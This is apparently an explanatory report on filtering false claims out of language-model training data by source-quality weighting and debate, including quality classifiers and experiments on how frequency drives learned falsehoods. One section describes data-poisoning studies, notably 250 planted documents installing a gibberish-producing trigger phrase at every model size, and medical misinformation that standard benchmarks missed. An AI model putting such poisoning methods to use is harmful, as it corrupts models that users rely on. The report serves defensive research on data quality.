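# Source-quality weighting and debate-based filtering against false claims in language-model training data

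## What the two proposals are and which errors they could remove

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, which can contain trillions of words, mostly copied from the public web. Some of that text is false, and models repeat some of the falsehoods as answers. Two proposals would address this problem in the corpus itself. Source-quality weighting gives text from reliable sources more influence on what the model learns. Debate-based filtering keeps, weights or drops a claim depending on how well it holds up when challenged. Either method, if strict enough to remove false claims, may also remove true ones that few people wrote down.

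### How developers assemble a corpus

The largest source of training data is usually Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by an automated program. Developers add books, reference works, academic papers and computer code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a second web collection gathered by following links, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. The developers sampled the link-based collection more heavily for its size than Common Crawl because they thought it better. Training went over its 19 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) 2.9 times, but covered only 44% of Common Crawl's 410 billion.

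*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a recent corpus in much more detail. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult content, repetitive or non-English pages, and pages of unsuitable length, which left 38.8 billion. Removing repeated text (deduplication) cut that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality, and the developers sampled high-scoring documents more often. The final mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

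No step in that sequence checks statements against the facts. Deduplication comes closest to filtering out a popular myth because it deletes verbatim copies, but it misses versions that people retell in their own words, since each is a distinct document.

### What prediction rewards

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that actually follows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the loss for whole documents as

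L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)],

where x is a document drawn from the training text and p̂(x) is the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Truth does not enter the formula. If most pages that mention a habit also blame it for a disease, a model that expects the disease to come next will score well, whether or not the habit causes it. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems come to mislead people, draws the same distinction between mimicking text and modelling the world accurately.

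How often a claim appears in training strongly affects whether a model learns it. An exposure is one instance of the model training on a given claim. Lu and Zhang (2026) defined this unit exactly in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, a study of low-precision arithmetic. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birth date and an employer, and counted one exposure each time a model trained on a short biography stating all six. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. When the biographies were mixed with ordinary web text, the models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the learning happened between about 10 and 100 exposures.

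Those models were tiny, with roughly 40 million parameters, so the threshold of eight should not be applied to a commercial system. The dependence on frequency also appears in more realistic training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training and reported a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalls it correctly.

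### Learned falsehoods and fabrications

A learned falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because it appeared in the training text. For example, when asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the source of this example, contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, as expected if better predictors copy popular errors more faithfully.

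Lin and colleagues discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% does not estimate how models do on ordinary questions. The figure is also old. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training, the later stage that refines a pretrained model, reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The benefit of cleaning the corpus is therefore only what it adds to that reduction.

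A fabrication is a false answer that the model invents rather than repeats from a training document. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. These dates probably did not come from three web pages; the model had learned what a birthday looks like and supplied one each time. Better data would not remove every error of this kind. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derives a minimum rate of fabrication on certain rare facts even for a corpus without errors.

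The proportion of false answers of each kind varies by subject. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched pretraining corpora for false statements that models had produced. Between 38% and 72% of the non-existent software packages that models told users to import appeared in the corpus, depending on the model. When models invented meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names seldom occurred in the same document. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the corpus often contained the right one, so the error arose despite good data.

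Even the 72% overstates the share of errors that a filter for truth could remove. It is based on 21 of 29 package names, and the corpus was a stand-in for training data that the model's developer had not released. When Ravichander and colleagues read a sample of the matching documents, they found names that made sense in context, such as a programmer's own local file or a package since withdrawn. The model had taken these names out of context, and the documents contained no false claim to delete.

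Cleaning the corpus therefore acts directly only on learned falsehoods. Deleting the pages that assert a myth removes text that training rewards the model for reproducing, but an invented birthday does not come from a page that could be deleted. Cleaning can also indirectly reduce or increase fabrication. Repeating a reliable page can reduce it by giving the model more exposures to the facts on that page. Deleting the only page that records a fact can increase it, because the model is then left to guess unless later training has taught it to abstain by saying that it does not know.

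### The two proposals

Under source-quality weighting, a developer estimates how reliable each source is and turns the estimate into a weight w. Training then minimises the sum of w × loss over all documents, or samples documents in proportion to w, which has much the same effect. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, suggest giving extra weight to authoritative sources on sensitive topics, and filtering or downweighting medical pages that rely heavily on low-impact journals. Developers can already weight sources. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered openly licensed text from 30 sources, including old books, wikis, court decisions and parliamentary records. In training, they repeated some sources six times and used only a quarter of others, according to estimated quality. The proposal is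 new in basing the weight on how often a source is right. Trusted text is scarce, though. If the Olmo 3 developers had repeated their encyclopedic text ten times, it would still have made up less than half a percent of the mix.

Debate-based filtering evaluates a claim by what happened when somebody disputed it, or what would happen if somebody did. The term covers two procedures. One uses the record of past human disputes. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes how Wikipedia's volunteer editors argue over wording, vet sources and settle disputes in public. Fact-checks and published rebuttals provide similar records. A filter could look up whether anyone contested a claim and how the dispute ended. A claim is unchallenged if nobody in the available record has disputed it.

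The other procedure is a debate in which models argue for and against a claim and a judge decides. In the version Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes, two models debate for three rounds, and a third then picks the correct side from their arguments alone, without seeing the original data. AWS suggests labeling raw text with these verdicts and then pretraining larger models on it. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) uses a looser form with no assigned sides and no judge. Several models revise their answers after reading a summary of one another's, and the majority answer becomes training data.

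The record of human disputes doesn't cover most claims, because people dispute only what they care about. Models can debate any claim, but they may have no evidence when the subject is obscure.

### A myth and a village bridge

Suppose that 5,000 pages of the corpus repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, while two pages correctly say that a small village rebuilt its footbridge in 1911. One of the two is on the parish council's site, and the other is by a local historian. The village is imaginary, but it stands for thinly documented subjects, which are real subjects that only a few documents in the corpus discuss.

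With Common Crawl sampled at GPT-3's rate of 0.44, the myth gets about 2,200 exposures and the bridge 0.88. If each page has an independent 44% chance of selection, the model misses both bridge pages almost one time in three, before any truth filter runs. A filter that catches 99% of the myth pages still lets 50 through. Those pages supply about 22 exposures, which is within the range where Lu and Zhang's small models learned their facts, though this comparison ignores the pages that contradict the myth. If the same filter wrongly removes both bridge pages, the bridge disappears from the data.

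Some sensible rules would make those mistakes. Ferentinos and colleagues worry that a hostile group can easily become the leading source on topics about which little has been written. They recommend looking for multiple authoritative sources and flagging topics that are heavily discussed, but only by relatively unknown sources. The bridge would not be flagged, because only two pages discuss it. But a filter that required several authoritative sources would probably reject the bridge's date, since only a parish council and a local historian vouch for it. The effect of a debate rule depends on how it treats claims that nobody has challenged. A rule that keeps only claims that have survived a challenge would delete the date, because nobody ever questioned it. A rule that keeps every claim that has not lost a challenge would keep the date, but it would also keep a wrong date that nobody had challenged.

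### What a filter can act on, and what it can do

A filter can be applied to whole sources, single documents or individual claims. Rating sources takes the least work, and Kandpal and colleagues had only 30 to consider. The quality classifier in *Olmo 3* works on documents, which the developers sorted into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) provides a small-scale precedent for filtering claims. The researchers removed incorrect claims from documents and merged the rest into a set for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. The web portion of the Olmo 3 mix has 3.15 billion documents, so at ten claims each, a filter would have to check more than 30 billion claims.

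Debate-based filtering is more precise than source-quality weighting because it judges individual claims, while a source rating treats everything from a source alike. For example, a parish council's website might give the right date for a bridge and, one paragraph later, present an old legend about a well as history.

A developer can do four things with a piece of text after judging it. These options differ most in what happens when the judgement is wrong.

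| Action | What the developer does | Result if the filter wrongly condemns the bridge pages |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Leaves the text out of the corpus | The model never meets the date |
| Downweight | Samples the text less often or scales down its loss | Expected exposures, already below one, fall further |
| Label | Attaches words or a special token that give the text's origin or reliability | The model can still meet the date, marked as doubtful |
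| Rewrite | Replaces the statement with a supposed correction | The corpus gains a false date |

Dropping text has a drawback even when the verdict is correct. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, cautions that examples of misinformation may help a model recognise and criticise it, and suggests testing this by training versions with more and less of the material. That is a reason to consider labelling pages that repeat the knuckle myth, which would keep the text and add a warning.

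Rewriting looks the riskiest of the four, and some evidence suggests that debate does it poorly. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) tested debate between models on data cleaning, the correction of faulty datasets. Debate raised the score for detecting errors by 27.4 percentage points but lowered performance by 1.6 to 15.5 points on tasks where the models had to generate output. One configuration did beat a single model at generation, by 5.3 points, but it relied on a separate critic that could check its objections by running code, which can't be done for a claim about when a village rebuilt its bridge.

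## How false claims in training text become false answers

Documents in a large corpus often contradict one another. Some pages say knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, others say it doesn't, and the same model trains on all of them. Its answer depends on how many times it trains on each claim, what share of the pages about the subject supports each side, and whether the false pages make the same claim.

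### When documents disagree

Suppose a sentence appears in a corpus with two different endings, one true and one false, and the false ending appears 70% of the time. Pretraining trains a model to match the frequencies in its text, so a model with no other information to go on will give the false ending a probability of about 70%. If it always outputs the most probable ending, it will answer falsely every time.

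A model is more likely to repeat a false claim when the false pages agree with each other. Suppose 40 pages give the correct year of a battle and 60 give a wrong one. If all 60 give the same wrong year, the model will favour that year by 60% to 40%. If they are split evenly among twelve wrong years, each wrong year appears on only 5% of the pages, and the correct year becomes the most probable answer even though most pages are wrong.

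Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether correct answers have any advantage beyond this splitting of the errors. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved twice, once correctly and once incorrectly. In one corpus the errors were random slips. In another, the wrong derivations for each type of problem all used the same false rule, for instance that a(b + c) equals ab + c. In both corpora half the derivations were wrong, so the main difference was whether the errors followed a pattern.

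Researchers usually measure such a preference by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. That comparison favours the truth automatically when errors scatter, as in the example of the battle. Krestnikov instead listed every wrong derivation that the error generator could have produced and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)],

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a derivation and the sum runs over all the wrong ones. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus scores exactly 50%.

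With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and a second corpus from a different generator gave 59.4%. The first model scored 87.4% on the usual one-against-one comparison, so most of the apparent advantage of truth came from the splitting. With a consistent false rule, scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across four model sizes, and from 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only derivations of equal length. Larger models of a newer design, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, behaved similarly, scoring 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent rule.

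In these corpora, models favoured correct answers because the errors had no pattern to learn, and being true gave an answer no further advantage. The kind of error also affected what the models wrote. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, compared with 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule.

The reason unpredictable errors lose to correct answers remains uncertain. Krestnikov first proposed that training favours whichever set of answers takes less information to describe, so a more complicated false system would lose by more. Two experiments designed to show this raised only the one-against-one scores, and the revised paper withdraws the claim. In an exception to the main result, a consistent false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem lost to the correct answer, which held 55.6% at 86 million parameters.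 Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

Links between claims also seem to matter. When Krestnikov tied problems containing a false rule to checks in other areas of mathematics, the 86-million-parameter models preferred the correct version in 60.5% of pairs, up from 51.4%. Models might therefore favor a myth less often if it conflicts with well-documented facts than if it is isolated. However, this experiment used only the one-against-one comparison, so the rise may not reflect a real preference.

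The evidence is limited for both small and large models. On the main corpus, the advantage over random errors appeared only in the largest of the four original models. The measure is also unreliable for small models. On a related corpus with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1% when it should have scored 100%. Even the 3-billion-parameter models are far smaller than commercial systems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those.

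Natural text is harder to test, because nobody can list every false version of a paragraph. Krestnikov replaced names throughout 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, turning every "France" into "Japan", and mixed the altered paragraphs with originals. The models preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they again did not favor true text over consistently false text. The true and false paragraphs were equally well written, but reliable and unreliable web pages often differ in style. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models followed the more formal text when their sources conflicted. That tendency could make answers more or less accurate, depending on whether the true or false claims are written more formally.

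### Each side's share of the text

Once a falsehood is consistent, its share of the text matters a great deal. Krestnikov varied this share for the smallest model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) did something similar with real facts in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They continued training small models from Alibaba's open Qwen family on sentences about capital cities. For each targeted country, 465 sentences named the true capital, and another 500 or 1,000 named a false one, such as Berlin for France. They then checked which capital the model gave a higher probability.

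| Experiment | False share of the conflicting text | Cases in which the model favoured the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Krestnikov, consistent false rule | 50% | 52.8% |
| | 60% | 72.2% |
| | 70% | 85.3% |
| | 80% | 90.4% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, 500 false sentences | 52% | 54.5% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, 1,000 false sentences | 68% | 100% |

In both experiments, the false claim led the true one by more in the answers than in the training text, as one would expect if the model picks the more probable of two options. The Qwen models had presumably learned the real capitals in their original training, but 1,000 sentences per country overrode that knowledge.

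The capital experiment doesn't separate the effect of the false sentences' share from the effect of their repetition, because adding false sentences to a fixed number of true ones raises both. It was also extreme, since the false sentences made up between 21% and 35% of the training tokens and the model trained on them three times.

Errors gain less from outnumbering the correct answer when they differ from one another. When Krestnikov gave each problem one correct derivation and four different random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 36.1% of the probability to the correct derivation, well above the 20% that its frequency would predict.

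### How little false text is enough

A false claim can dominate the text on its own subject even if it makes up almost none of the corpus. Two studies from 2025 planted very small amounts of text and measured the effect.

A study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* examined medical misinformation in training data. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where lead researcher Eric Oermann works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the corrupted models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions but does not make clear whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. The effect was modest either way, and it came from prompts that the review describes as adversarial.

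The amount is also larger than the percentage suggests. In a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens, or 59,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. The researchers aimed the misinformation at medical topics, so its share of the text on those topics must have been much higher than 0.001%.

The second study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, counted documents instead. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more ordinary text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to plant a specific behaviour to each corpus. Models of every size learned the behaviour with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents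 were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a more than twentyfold dilution made little difference.

However, the planted documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise, not to repeat a false claim. A trigger phrase presumably has almost no other uses in the corpus, so nothing contradicted the planted documents, whereas a corpus that contains a myth about knuckles also contains pages that deny it. The figure of 250 therefore seems most relevant to false claims that no other document contradicts. Even there the number could differ, since Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training.

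The study does show that false text's share of the whole corpus can be a poor guide to its influence. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, observes that inaccurate or outdated web pages can also bias a model's output, even when no attacker is involved.

### From a false answer to a false decision

Most of these experiments test a model with a direct question or a choice between two completions. People also use models to write summaries and support decisions, where a false belief may have more or less effect than it does in these tests.

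Tian and Rizoiu measured the difference with a game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital of a country and the false one from training. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The researchers trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false sentences per target country and then tested them. Because further training can damage a model even when every sentence in it is true, they also trained each model separately on the same material with 1,000 additional true sentences in place of the false ones.

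In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, their answers led to it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The game's design explains part of this gap because the rule can tolerate one wrong answer, and the false capital wins only if several answers point to it. But the effect was already weaker on single questions than in direct tests. When a question separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false capital's side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

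Training on false claims also caused mistakes other than the planted answer. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 percentage points more often. Some answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and the rule can give a third city when answers are mixed in this way.

A model could answer a direct question correctly and still be harmed by false training. After 500 false sentences per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which false training turned a correct choice into the false capital. In these cases, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one before the false training, and only about 1.2 times as probable afterwards. A developer who judged a filter by direct questions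 alone would count all 15 as successes.

The second part of the study used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model (the main text and the appendix name different versions) on data in which 100 passages from the posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. In other runs, they replaced those passages with corrected versions or neutral text.

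The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 3 of 36 from models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183; others gave 13, 18 or 133. The sample is small, and the three runs on false posts varied widely, with 5, 2 and 8 false claims in 12 answers each.

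To find out which part of the posts caused the claim, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but mentioned "arrests for arson" led models to falsely claim arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave the wrong number, 183, but described the people as charged never led to claims of arrests, although the models repeated the wrong number in 41.7% of answers. A filter that checks only figures would therefore miss the wording that produced the false claims of arrests.

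### What an incomplete filter achieves

No filter will catch every copy of a false claim. What the remaining copies do depends first on how much text opposes them. Let F be the number of pages that assert the claim and T the number that give the correct answer. If a filter removes a fraction c of the false pages and mistakenly removes a fraction e of the true ones, the false share of what remains is

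F(1 − c) / [F(1 − c) + T(1 − e)].

If 5,000 pages repeat the knuckle myth and another 500 correct it, 91% of the pages are false before filtering. A filter that catches 80% of the myth pages and keeps all the correct ones deletes 4,000 pages, but the remaining 1,000 false pages still outnumber the correct ones two to one. If the model picks the more common answer, those deletions may prevent hardly any false answers. Catching 90% produces a tie, and catching 95% leaves two correct pages for every false one. Most of the benefit therefore comes within a narrow range of catch rates, and a developer can't tell from the catch rate alone whether the filter has reached that range.

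That range shifts if the filter also removes corrections by mistake. Pages that debunk a myth usually repeat it first, so a crude filter could confuse them with pages that assert it. If it removes half of the 500 corrections, it has to remove 95% of the myth pages to leave as many corrections as myth pages.

Giving reliable text more weight would have the opposite effect. If training uses each of the 500 corrections twice, filtering out 80% of the myth pages is enough for the corrections to match the myth pages that remain. This assumes that repeating a page has as much effect as adding a separate one, which may not be true. Still, it suggests that source-quality weighting could achieve some of what a stricter filter would, without deleting more text.

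If no pages contradict a false claim, however, the false share stays at 100% until the filter removes every copy, so the filter can work only by cutting exposures below the number a model needs to learn the claim. If 5,000 pages make the claim, the filter has to catch 98% of them to leave 100, which was too few to plant a behaviour in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Lu and Zhang's results with very small models suggest that models may learn facts from far fewer exposures than that.

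A larger corpus makes this harder. If a developer collects ten times as much web text and finds ten times as many copies of the claim, a filter with the same catch rate lets through ten times as many. If the number of copies a model needs to learn the claim stays roughly constant, as it did for the trigger behaviour, a filter that was good enough for the smaller corpus could fail on the larger one.

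The copies of a false claim that survive filtering are also unlikely to be a random sample. A filter may catch garbled versions that contradict one another but miss a well-written version that hundreds of sites have adapted. The remaining falsehoods would then be consistent, and in most of Krestnikov's experiments, models showed no tendency to discount consistent falsehoods. Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors would evade filters that rely on the diversity of text.

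One run by Tian and Rizoiu provides a little direct evidence about partial removal. It used 25 of the false bushfire passages instead of 100. The model claimed arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 in the matching run with all 100. A single run can't show how the effect depends on the amount of false text, but this one gives no sign that removing three quarters of it helped.

Removing false text before training also seems safer than relying on later training with clean text to correct its effects. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the behaviours they had planted. But the false capitals persisted when Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the affected countries, and the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

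Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, but performance in the game depended on the earlier corpus. In one experiment, false sentences had replaced all the true ones about the target countries. After correction, the models favoured the true capital in at least 96% of direct tests but picked it in only 10.8% of game rounds, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never trained on the false sentences scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction. In another experiment, the earlier corpus had kept the true sentences beside the false ones, and the corrected models scored 82.7%. The two experiments also differed in other ways, and Tian and Rizoiu do not attribute the contrast to the true sentences alone. If those sentences did help, a filter that deletes true pages along with false ones would make any false claim it misses harder to correct later.

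## What existing quality filters measure

Most of today's quality filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that somebody has chosen as good. Developers did not design these filters to catch false statements, and a well-written false page can score very high. The score could still be a rough guide to truth, depending on what raises and lowers it.

### How a classifier scores a page

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) describes the standard recipe for quality filtering. A developer starts with a raw web crawl and a much smaller reference set of trusted text, such as encyclopedia articles or worked answers to questions. A program turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places documents with similar wording and subjects near one another. The developer then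 trains a simple classifier on equal numbers of documents from the two collections to tell them apart. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to have come from the reference set. The developer ranks the pages by score and keeps the top fraction, perhaps 20% or 1%.

An ideal classifier of this kind would give a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)],

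where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of such a page in the reference set and in the raw crawl. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. If recipes make up 5% of both collections, a typical recipe scores 0.5. If physics explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl, they score 0.91. They rank above recipes even though the reference set contains five times as many recipes.

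A false claim lowers the score only if it is rarer in the reference set than on the web and the classifier can detect it. The classifier is unlikely to detect a single wrong statement. A page saying that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and a page denying it share nearly all their words, so their embeddings probably lie close together. Even an ideal classifier would have little data about the village bridge, because a reference set is unlikely to mention it.

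### From Reddit votes to educational value

OpenAI used votes instead of a classifier to filter WebText, its corpus for GPT-2, keeping pages linked from Reddit posts that had received at least three upvotes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a public replica and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of its documents. An upvote shows that a reader liked a link, which can happen even when the story is false.

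For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary Common Crawl pages. A page stayed in the corpus if a random number exceeded one minus its score, so some low-scoring pages got through. Gao (2021) reports in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that the filter still discarded about 98.7% of the data. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text that had passed a similar filter at different settings. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. Text resembling books and medical abstracts also became scarcer at the stricter settings. Gao suspects an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it.

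*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, a corpus filtered by a classifier with a different reference set. That set combines OpenHermes, a collection of model-written text for training assistants, with explanations from a Reddit forum. The finished corpus keeps roughly 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

FineWeb-Edu uses a language model's ratings in place of a reference set. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and used it to score the rest. Keeping pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Lowering the threshold to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according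 to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on another web corpus.

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exams than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered FineWeb. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scoring prompt for a new filter developed at Google.

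Scores of this kind can also set weights. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes using a classifier's score both to filter documents and to weight them. A developer could easily reuse such a score for source-quality weighting, but the weights would then reflect whatever the score measures.

### What raises a score

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether quality scores track factual reliability. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value implies the shares passing any given cut-off differed by at most about two percentage points. The experiment did not compare true articles with false ones, because the ratings apply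 to whole outlets and unreliable outlets also print true stories. It does show that this filter would not have helped distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones.

Subject and style had much larger effects. Gururangan and colleagues also scored opinion pieces from US high-school newspapers. On a scale of 0 to 100, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points, while writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5. Articles from rural schools scored lower than those from urban schools, even after controlling for home values, school size and local education levels, but those demographic factors together explained only about 14% of the variation. In a separate set of 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question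 predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

The same feature can raise a page's score under one filter and lower it under another. Longer pieces scored higher with GPT-3's reference set, but shorter pages scored higher when Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of mostly short texts. The bias toward shorter pages disappeared only after they also shortened the web pages used to train the classifier.

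Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, aiming to keep the information the same. They then ran three educational-quality classifiers on both versions. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by more than 0.4. At a cut-off of 3, the rewriting got roughly 5% to 7% of pages past a filter that had rejected the originals. FineWeb-Edu's scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

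Automatic rewriting makes mistakes, so it may have changed the content of some of those pages as well as their style. The ratings that the classifiers learned to imitate are also part of the problem. On 100 pages chosen from those whose scores changed most, human raters following FineWeb-Edu's instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did.

### A fluent false article and a clumsy true page

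A 1,600-word article could claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and be wrong only in that conclusion. Its description of joints and cartilage could be accurate and written in the third person. A parish council's 200-word page about a bridge might use "we" throughout and mix the bridge's history with notices about a jumble sale, but give the correct date of 1911.

In the regression on school opinion pieces, a page an eighth as long would score about 26 points lower, and the first-person writing would lower the score by another 5. Those numbers may not apply to other kinds of text, but both effects favour the false article. Its subject probably helps too, since science pages are among the highest scorers in FineWeb-Edu. The parish page's subject could raise or lower its score, because Penedo and colleagues found that their classifier increased the share of pages about history and reduced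 the share about places and travel.

Changing "causes" to "does not cause" wherever the claim appears could be enough to correct the false article, and changing 1911 to 1921 would make the parish page false. Neither edit should change the score much, because the length, tone and subject stay the same. Rewriting the parish page in an encyclopedic style would probably raise its score, whether or not the date was correct. A filter needs evidence from outside the page to tell the true version from the false one, such as whether independent sources agree with it.

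### Why these filters still improve models

If the scores are such a poor measure of truth, something else must explain the better exam results. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web pages selected with various reference sets. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose as they kept a smaller, higher-scoring fraction of pages.

For most reference sets, stricter filtering made models better at predicting the reference text only up to a point. With the strictest filters, some models predicted it worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. These results conflict with the usual explanation, that filtered text resembles the reference set, because closer resemblance should improve the predictions.

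This happens because the score is a ratio. A page ranks high if it resembles the reference set and is unlike the rest of the web, so the filter removes text similar to the more ordinary parts of the reference set. When the researchers split one reference set into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth but sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most similar to the exam questions.

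Training on filtered web text could beat training on the reference text itself, even when there was enough reference text to avoid repetition. The researchers used the 20% of the crawl most similar to OpenOrca as a new reference set, and a model trained directly on it scored 50.1%. They also used the set as the reference for a second classifier. A model trained on the top 1% of pages chosen by that classifier scored 53.8%.

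Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score ranks text sensibly by quality. They proposed that if one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should predict the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set itself. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in some documents, but it did not hold for the classifier's ranking. Training on pages with middling scores sometimes gave better results than training on pages with the highest scores.

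They conclude that such filters are useful mainly for removing bad data in bulk. That can help a model learn facts, because less of its training goes on spam and broken pages.

### When unfiltered text wins

Even the case for removing bad data may weaken as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered text when computation is plentiful and text is limited. They trained models repeatedly on the same text and looked for the lowest loss each dataset could produce at any model size and training length.

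Training on all of Common Crawl would have cost too much, so they drew random pools of about 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy of it. Their models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters.

| Filter | What it removes | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
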